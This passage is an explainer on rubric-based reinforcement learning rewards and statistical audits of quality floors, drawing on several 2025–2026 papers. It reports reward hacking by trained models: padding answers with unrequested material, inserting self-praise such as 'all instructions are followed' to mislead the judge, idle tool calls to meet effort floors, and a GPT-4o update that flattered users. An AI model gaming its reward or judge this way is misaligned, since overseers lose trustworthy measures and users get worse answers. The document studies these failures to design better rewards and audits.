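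Results in other fields were mixed. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model's answers in 262 of 300 comparisons, while GPT-5.6-luna nearly always preferred the untrained model's when it had a preference. The trained model's science answers were more complete but more repetitive, though a researcher surveying a field might still want them. For writing tasks, both judges nearly always preferred the trained model. Rewarding coverage therefore does the most harm when extra material makes a decision harder.

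### What the reward favored before training

The researchers also measured the incentives directly by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how each edit changed the reward, on a 100-point scale. The table also includes two alternative rewards that group the criteria, one with the original wording and one, called ProRubric, with new wording.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Original criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
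|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, deleting the most important advice changed the reward no more than harmless rewording did, and naming one item raised the reward by more than the deletion lowered it. Adding correct but unrequested content raised the reward far more, by 22.7 points, which explains why the trained model wrote so much.

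Even under ProRubric, deleting the key advice lowered scores by only 2.2 points. This is probably because many of the untrained model's answers already failed the group that contained this advice, so deleting it could lower their scores only slightly.

### One rubric scored in two ways

Suppose the rubric for the user with chest pain has nine criteria in four groups. A short answer tells the user to call an ambulance now and rest, and explains that an aching arm can be a sign of a heart attack. A long answer suggests rest and a doctor's appointment this week, then lists conditions, tests, risk factors and ways to prevent heart disease.

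| Group | Criteria and weights | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent action | Call an ambulance now (2), rest (1) | 3 | 1 |
| Cause | Name a heart attack (1), explain the aching arm (1) | 2 | 1 |
| Tests | Name the tests (1), explain what they show (1) | 0 | 1 |
| Background | Other causes (1), risk factors (1), prevention (1) | 0 | 3 |
| Total as a sum | | 5 | 6 |
| Total if only complete groups count | | 5 | 3 |

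The sum favors the long answer because its background material makes up for the missing ambulance. This is the same compensation that average floors allow between prompts, but it happens within one response. If a group counts only when the response meets all of its criteria, the short answer wins. The grouped reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k \prod_{i \in k} q_i}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where q_i is 1 if the response meets criterion i and 0 otherwise, and w_k is the total weight of group k. Before dividing by the total weight, naming the tests always adds 1 point to the sum. In the grouped version, it adds 2 points multiplied by the chance that the response also explains what the tests show. If that chance is 10%, naming them is worth only 0.2 points.

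Grouping can't penalise a fault that no criterion mentions. Suppose a third answer meets all nine criteria but puts the ambulance advice at the end of a long essay. It gets 10 points under either method. A failure clause can penalise this fault by cancelling a group's points under a stated condition, such as "fails if other material delays the advice to call an ambulance". The essay then loses the 3 points for urgent action, but it still beats the short answer by 7 to 5 because the reward adds the groups together.

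### What grouping recovered

ProRubric combines both ideas. Before training, a language model sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups, rewrites each group as a short paragraph and adds a failure clause. For a question about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, it sorted 32 criteria into four groups covering emergency care, possible causes, tests and clear communication.

The researchers compared ProRubric with other changes to the reward:

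| Version of Qwen3-4B | Coverage | Appropriateness | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the token limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, revised weights | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, strong KL penalty | 28.4 | 49.3 | 4,100 |
| Weighted sum plus an appropriateness criterion | 33.7 | 34.2 | 10,600 |
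| Original criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| Original criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric plus an appropriateness criterion | 35.3 | 43.1 | 9,200 |

ProRubric beat the weighted sum on both scores, but its appropriateness was 17 points below the untrained model's. Its responses were more than three times as long as the untrained model's, as we would expect when each extra group still adds to the reward.

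Halving the token limit made responses 42% shorter but hardly changed appropriateness. This result is too weak to support the researchers' conclusion that length isn't the cause, because even the shortened responses were more than twice as long as the untrained model's, and the versions that stayed close to the original length kept most of their appropriateness. In a better test, the trained models had the same limit of 2,048 tokens. ProRubric beat the weighted sum in 83% of the medical comparisons that had a clear winner, so the content of the responses also mattered.

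The KL penalty is a more useful remedy than the paper suggests. With the strong penalty, the weighted sum still kept about a third of its gain in coverage, so the penalty did not restore appropriateness only by stopping learning, as the paper describes. With a weaker penalty, ProRubric reached 30.5 for coverage and 48.0 for appropriateness, a combination many developers would prefer to either score alone.

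Ordinary fine-tuning on sample responses released with the rubrics raised appropriateness even higher, to 66.3, and gave about the same coverage as ProRubric. However, it lowered accuracy on MedQA, a medical exam, by 5.7 points, while ProRubric lowered it by 0.1. For developers who already have good sample answers, fine-tuning on them is worth trying before building a more elaborate reward.

### Missing criteria or a faulty sum

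Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had earlier reported a similar reversal in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* and attributed it to what the rubrics left out. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using rubrics from the collection that also supplied ProRubric's medical rubrics. Three frontier models then compared the trained medical model with the original. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not.

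On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The rubrics help explain this pattern, since about 90% of their weight rewarded responses for containing something and only 9% rewarded them for being correct or avoiding unwanted content. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. The share of safety disclaimers that responses included also rose, from 26% to 60%.

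Mahmoud and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational, and they trained only once in each setting. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes much of the damage to adding up the criteria, even if the criteria stay the same.

Missing criteria can't be the whole problem, because regrouping the existing criteria word for word raised appropriateness by 8.9 points in the experiments with Qwen3-4B. The sum can't be the whole problem either, because adding one criterion to it raised appropriateness by 8.2 points. That criterion asked the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the user. ProRubric with the added criterion gained 17.1 points.

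Both faults therefore seem to matter, and the claim in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* that the medical criteria "are not to blame" is too strong. The added criterion closely resembles what the physicians' criteria measure, so its benefit may be overstated. ProRubric's success isn't clear evidence against the sum either, because its failure clauses cover faults that the original rubrics omitted, and a judge that gives one overall score can also mark a response down for unlisted faults. Only the word-for-word grouping isolates the effect of the sum, and it recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. In science, it recovered much less.

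### Mistakes by the judge

A good rubric can still fail if the judge gives credit for criteria that a response doesn't meet. Mahmoud and colleagues separated this problem from rubric design by training with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge newly marked as met and measured how much of that credit all three frontier judges rejected.

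With the weak judge, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't trend upward. In medicine, with the weak judge, the rejected share also rose by about 25 percentage points for larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

The researchers sorted about 53,000 such errors into three types of similar frequency: the judge gave full credit for part of a criterion, assumed something the response never stated, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one. The most common specific error, at 33%, was giving credit when the response supplied only one of two things a criterion required.

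That error is a particular risk for grouped criteria, because a group is one long criterion with many parts. In both grouped versions above, the judge gave one verdict per group. Developers could instead have the judge check each criterion separately and combine the results with a program, but this makes the reward sensitive to the opposite error. If the judge wrongly rejects 5% of the criteria that a response meets, a response that satisfies all eight criteria in a group will pass only 66% of the time.

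Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that doesn't need outside judges. The current model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure how probable those answers are under the same model without the rubric. This probability usually peaked near the same point in training as the frontier judges' rubric scores, so it can show when to stop. It can't reveal criteria missing from the rubric, because the answers written with the rubric have the same gaps. In the medical run with the strong judge, the probability kept rising until the end, although judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

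### Responses that claim to meet every requirement

A model can also influence the judge by praising its own response. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions, with a reward of 1 if the judge found every criterion met and 0 otherwise. In early experiments, the model added claims such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the judge. In one sample response to a request for number jokes for a kindergarten class, the model follows each joke with a note on the requirements that joke meets, then revises one joke and prints the whole set again.

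The researchers trained a better judge on human decisions, which raised its agreement score from 0.515 to 0.728. They also added two criteria to every rubric. One requires the response to be free of oddities such as lengthy self-evaluation, and the other requires the last sentence to be complete. They report that these criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments, but they show only sample responses and give no rates. Cleaner responses can still be incorrect. In a sample from training with the better judge, a birthday invitation contains no self-praise but has ten exclamation marks, although the user allowed five.

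He and colleagues also compared their all-or-nothing reward with partial credit for each criterion. The all-or-nothing reward led to a score of 58.1% on their benchmark, against 53.6% for partial credit. This fits the case for grouping, but the benchmark also requires a response to meet every criterion, which gave the all-or-nothing reward an advantage. Partial credit did better on instructions carried over from earlier turns, at 64.4% against 56.4%.

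### Replacing opinions with checks

Self-praise has less effect when a program makes the decision. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to questions about images. If a criterion concerns a definite value, such as a time or a position in the image, a language model extracts the value from the response and a program compares it with the correct one. The extracting model has access to neither the correct value nor the image, so it can't fill in an answer missing from the response. A judge assesses the remaining criteria.

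The researchers tested the scoring system on responses designed to fool it:

| Scoring method | False credit, no final answer | False credit, adversarial responses |
|---|---|---|
| With program checks | 11.5% | 18.0% |
| Without program checks | 15.1% | 21.2% |
| With program checks, but nothing hidden from the model | 15.7% | 22.4% |

Hiding the correct value mattered about as much as the program check. The improvements are modest, partly because a language model still has to extract the value. The test also used a fixed set of responses, so it doesn't show how much gaming the checks prevent during training. Yu and colleagues argue that even small gaps matter because training can reinforce the same error repeatedly.

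Their method also divides criteria into essential and additional ones. The reward is zero if the response fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. If calling an ambulance were essential in the earlier example, the long answer would get zero reward, however much background it included. This prevents a high score in one group from making up for a low score in the other, which ProRubric allows. The rule doesn't penalize the essay that buries the advice unless the essential criterion also requires the advice to come first.

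Program checks work best for facts with a definite form. They can confirm that a response gives the right dose, but not that the explanation is clear enough for a worried parent to follow.

### Why a minimum amount of effort protects so little

A model can meet a floor on effort without even mentioning the required items, which it must do to game a completeness measure. Suppose a coding agent must make at least six tool calls, and training also penalizes running time. Listing a folder takes one second, and running the full tests takes 40. After two calls, the agent has a plausible fix. It can make the remaining four calls by listing folders, which takes four seconds in total, or by running the tests, which takes 160. Training therefore favors listing folders unless running the tests raises some other part of the reward.

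Raising the multiplier on this floor would make things worse, because it would increase the reward for another call without favoring useful calls over idle ones. A minimum number of reasoning tokens has the same weakness.

In one sample from He and colleagues, the model finished a birthday invitation, counted its exclamation marks and then rewrote the whole text several times. This looks like careful checking, but it makes the response less helpful because the user would have to search through the drafts for an invitation to use.

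It is better to reward the product of the work than the number of calls, as in the bug-finding experiments by Deng and colleagues. Developers who need to measure effort directly can remove individual calls from recorded runs and see whether the agent still reaches the same result. This would identify many idle calls, but it would take a lot of compute and would also mark some useful checks as idle because they only confirm that the work was already correct.

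### Would a rubric be safer as a floor?

All four papers used the rubric as something to maximise, so we can only infer that models would game it less if it were a floor. Training gives no credit above a floor, which is one reason to expect less gaming. If developers had set the floor at the untrained medical model's coverage of 26.6, it would have had no incentive to cover more criteria, and length pressure would have discouraged padding.

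Length pressure, however, encourages the model to meet the floor in as few words as possible. Suppose each explanation in the chest-pain rubric takes 60 tokens and every other criterion takes 10. With a floor of 7 points on the sum, the shortest passing answer takes 60 tokens and explains nothing. If only complete groups of criteria count, the shortest passing answer takes 120 tokens and has to explain either the aching arm or the tests. Grouping would still help, but under a floor the model is more likely to give a list without enough explanation than to write too much.

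The editing experiment supports the same conclusion. Naming an item raised the weighted sum by more than deleting the key recommendation lowered it, so a model could drop its most important advice and still meet the floor.

Developers should therefore give the key advice its own floor and multiplier, separate from the rest of the rubric. For medical questions, the floor could require the model to state the right level of urgency near the start of the answer in at least 98% of the cases that need it. A second floor on the grouped rubric score could keep the quality of the explanation from falling. Neither floor should depend on the number of words or tool calls.

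## Checking that the floor holds after training

A training log can show quality above the floor even when the finished model's outputs to users fall below it. The log uses the same score that the model was trained to keep above the floor, so if the model has learned to exploit errors in that score, the log shows higher quality than users get. The log also covers the training prompts, which the model may handle better than new ones. Finally, it averages over batches, often from several recent versions of the policy, so it can hide poor results on one group of prompts or from the final version.

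Choosing the version with the highest score adds another bias. Suppose developers save 20 versions that all have a true quality of 0.84, and measure each on 400 responses whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.26. The best of the 20 will score about 0.864 by chance and appear to clear a floor of 0.85. Deciding whether to accept the model therefore requires results on prompts that were not used to train or choose it.

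### A test that can return no model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* adds such a test to Safe RLHF. Its method, HC-RLHF, trains on one set of prompts and keeps another for a final test. If the model fails, HC-RLHF returns "No Solution Found", and the developers can go back to the original model.

For the test, the model answers m held-out prompts, and the cost model scores the answers. HC-RLHF accepts the model only if

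$$\bar C + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m} \;\le\; \tau$$

where C̄ is the mean cost, s is the standard deviation, τ is the limit and δ is the accepted risk of passing an unsafe model. The number t comes from Student's t distribution and is 1.28 for the paper's settings of 4,000 prompts and δ = 0.1. Suppose the limit is 0, the standard deviation is 4 and the mean cost is −0.10. The left side is then −0.02, and the model passes. With the same mean from only 1,000 prompts, it would be 0.06, and the model would fail.

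A model trained exactly to the limit would fail this test about 90% of the time, so HC-RLHF trains with a pessimistic constraint. It requires the mean cost plus K standard deviations to stay within the limit, where

$$K = 4\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,B-1}}{\sqrt B} + 2\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}}{\sqrt m}$$

and B is the batch size. The factors of 4 and 2, which the researchers chose by experiment, add a margin because training checks the constraint so often that some policies will meet it by luck.

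The paper proves that HC-RLHF returns an unsafe model with probability at most δ. Suppose δ is 0.1 and training produces only unsafe models. The test could still pass one in ten of them, and every model that passed would be unsafe. The guarantee therefore doesn't mean that a model that passes is 90% likely to be safe.

The researchers trained three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4o-mini found the HC-RLHF version of Llama more helpful than the Safe RLHF version in 55% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. For harmlessness, the figures were 46% and 29%, a lead only just small enough to be due to chance with so few prompts. The researchers also tried five cost limits, with one run each. Both methods met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12.

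The HC-RLHF paper checks its guarantee by running the method 30 times on the smallest model. Every candidate passed the safety test, and none proved unsafe on a larger held-out set. Thirty independent successes would put the failure rate below 9.5% with 95% confidence, just under the 10% the guarantee allows. But the runs resampled the same data, so they weren't fully independent. And because no candidate was found to be unsafe, the experiment doesn't show that the test can catch one.

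### The same test for a helpfulness floor

For a floor, the test checks a lower bound instead:

$$\bar q - t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m} \;\ge\; \tau$$

In the running example, a model that gives full answers 75% of the time has a mean quality of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.26. With 4,000 prompts and δ = 0.1, a model needs a measured mean of about 0.855 to pass a floor of 0.85, and a true mean of about 0.86 to pass 90% of the time. With 400 prompts, that true mean rises to about 0.88, so a larger test lets developers train closer to the floor.

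HC-RLHF's own margin would be much wider. With 128 responses per batch, K is about 0.5, and the policy would have to give full answers 90% of the time. That would raise mean quality to 0.94 and mean length from 650 to 740 tokens. Developers who care about length could use a smaller margin and accept that more candidates will fail.

The guarantee covers only the mean score, so good answers can offset bad ones. It also assumes that future prompts will resemble the test prompts, which may quickly stop being true with new users or a new product.

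The scoring model also needs a meaningful threshold. HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons, without the safety labels that made zero the boundary between safe and unsafe responses in Safe RLHF. A test can therefore establish with high confidence that the mean cost is below zero without showing that the responses are safe. A helpfulness floor has the same weakness if nothing ties its threshold to what counts as helpful enough.

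### How many prompts a pass requires

An auditor can count failures, such as answers that leave out a required step, instead of averaging scores. If the true failure rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent prompts is 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. Zero failures in 299 prompts therefore supports a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives 2,995 prompts for a rate below 0.1%.

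A test that allows no failures rejects many good models. Larger samples with a small allowance support the same claim and treat good models more fairly:

| Failures allowed | Prompts needed for a rate below 1% | Chance that a model with a true rate of 0.5% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 57% |

The auditor has to fix the number of allowed failures before testing, because adding prompts after each failure until the model passes would invalidate the confidence level.

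These figures also assume independent prompts. If 299 prompts come from about 30 templates with ten variants each, results within a template tend to agree. With a modest correlation of 0.1, the correction Kaur describes divides the sample size by 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The 299 prompts then count as about 157 independent ones, and zero failures supports only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1.9%.

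Sampling more responses to the same prompts helps find prompts that fail only some of the time, but it can't replace testing new prompts. A prompt that fails 20% of the time will pass all three of three samples about half the time. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 81.7% of prompt-model pairs showed no failure in three samples, and a few pairs accounted for most of the failures.

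### Groups missing from the sample

Suppose questions from people with a rare disease make up 0.5% of requests, and the model fails every one. A random sample of 299 prompts will contain none of these questions 22% of the time. If the model does well on everything else, the auditor will see no failures and correctly conclude that the overall rate is below 1%. But the overall rate doesn't show how often the model fails people with the disease, so the auditor needs 299 prompts from that group to support the same claim about them.

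*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) tests an automated evaluator and finds no false alarms among 20 components, which puts an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate. It states that this limit doesn't extend to kinds of component outside the sample. Kaur adds that if the prompts come from a benchmark, finding no failures sets no limit on the failure rate in real use unless something links the benchmark to real requests.

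### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

Language models often decide which answers count as failures, and a lenient judge can make a bad model look acceptable. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, correct for this with a small set of answers that people have also labelled. They use it to estimate how often the judge flags bad answers (T) and good ones (F). If the highest acceptable failure rate is α, the judge should flag a share of

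$$F + (T - F)\,\alpha$$

at that rate. Suppose at most 10% of answers may be incomplete, and the judge flags 50% of incomplete answers but only 1% of complete ones. The cutoff is then 5.9%. A developer who trusted the judge blindly would accept a model with 8% of its answers flagged, although its true failure rate would be about 14%.

The method lowers the cutoff further to allow for sampling error. With 10,000 judged answers and human labels on 50 incomplete and 450 complete ones, the cutoff drops to about 4.5%. Using a million judged answers instead would barely change it, because most of the uncertainty comes from the human labels.

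In tests on toxic comments, hate speech and Safe RLHF data, the method kept its false certification rate near the intended 5%. It was better than using the human labels alone only when the judge was accurate enough, and another family of methods often detected good models more reliably. Feng and colleagues warn that developers who choose a judge using the same labels they use to correct it will certify too many bad models.

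### Why audits can get harder as the model improves

Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, examine checkers that cover only one requirement of a task, such as the format of an answer. Suppose developers test such a checker by whether it predicts overall success. They measure AUC, the chance that it scores a random success above a random failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The result is

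$$\text{AUC} = (1-q)\,A_{\text{own}} + q\,A_{\text{cross}}$$

where q is the share of failed answers that still meet the checked requirement. A_own measures how well the checker separates successes from answers that break its own requirement, and A_cross how well it separates them from all other failures. A perfect checker that scores only its own requirement has an A_own of 1 and an A_cross of 0.5, so its AUC is 1 − q/2. As the model learns the requirement, q rises and the perfect checker appears to get worse.

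On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, training raised the success rate from 30% to 65%, while the AUC of a format checker fell from 0.92 to 0.51. The checker could still check format, with an A_own of 0.995.

Retraining a checker on the improved model's outputs can damage it. Cieślak and Łubiński tested this on software for processing heart recordings, which had to run within limits on time and memory. They retrained the checkers for these limits on outputs labelled by overall success. The checkers' AUC for their own limit fell by 0.09 to 0.12 for small neural networks and by 0.43 to 0.48 for tree-based checkers. When a selection system used the retrained checkers, it chose software that broke the limits 1.1 to 5.5 percentage points more often. Labelling outputs correctly for each limit didn't always prevent the damage, because the improved model's outputs contained so few violations,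 but adding an equal number of outputs from the older model did prevent it.

The experiments used small checkers, not language model judges. Developers can avoid the misleading AUC by labelling the requirement directly, but they would still need enough failures to label. After training on GSM8K, only about 4% of failed answers broke the format requirement, so collecting 100 format failures would take about 2,500 failed answers. An auditor should keep failures from earlier versions of the model, or create some by deleting a key step from good answers. Neither kind fully replaces the trained model's own failures, because the trained model may exploit errors that the older model never found.

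### The audit in order

1. Score fresh prompts with a measure that training didn't use, such as human ratings or a judge corrected with human labels. Set the thresholds and sample sizes before looking at any results.
2. Break the results down by prompt group, and look separately at the worst tenth of responses. Each group that matters needs a large enough sample for its own confidence bound.
3. Repeat the test under different levels of pressure, from none to the tightest length limit, the highest price per call and the strictest safety instruction that the model will face. Combinations matter as well. Anthropic found that its word limit hurt coding quality together with other changes to the prompt, and it now plans a broad set of evaluations for every such change.
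4. Run the original model on the same prompts and at the same settings. If the two models' scores on a prompt have a correlation of 0.7, using the same prompts cuts the standard error of the difference by about 45%.
5. Have people read the shortest or cheapest outputs that pass. Pressure moves the model towards these, so gaming is likely to show up there first.

The readers need the power to block a release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that did well in automatic evaluations and a small user trial. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. It began withdrawing the update days later because the model flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger. OpenAI now commits to blocking releases based on such judgments even when the metrics look good.

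Suppose developers train an assistant to give shorter answers, with a floor of 0.85 on its mean score, and the audit produces these results:

| Check | Before training | After training | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training score, mean | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.85 | Pass |
| Human rating, mean (lower bound) | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.85 | Pass |
| Human rating, Portuguese prompts | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.80 | Fail |
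| Human rating, worst tenth of responses | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.50 | Fail |
| Human rating with a 100-word limit | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.80 | Fail |
| Shortest passing answers that readers find usable | 46 of 50 | 29 of 50 | 45 of 50 | Fail |

Both averages pass, but the developers should reject this model. Raising the overall floor to 0.90 would be a poor fix, because the model could meet it by improving English answers that are already good.

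The developers should fix the measure first, because any new floor would otherwise enforce the same faulty score. They should find out what the 21 unusable answers lack, add it to the rubric or the comparisons, and retrain the reward model. They can then give Portuguese prompts their own floor and multiplier. If the worst tenth still fails, they can add a tail limit. They can also include the 100-word limit in training with a separate floor, or stop offering that setting.

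The retrained model needs a new test on new prompts, and each attempt is another chance for a model below the floor to pass. At δ = 0.1, if five models in a row are just below it, the chance that at least one passes is about 41%. Developers who expect up to five attempts can limit the total risk to 10% by testing each model at δ = 0.02.
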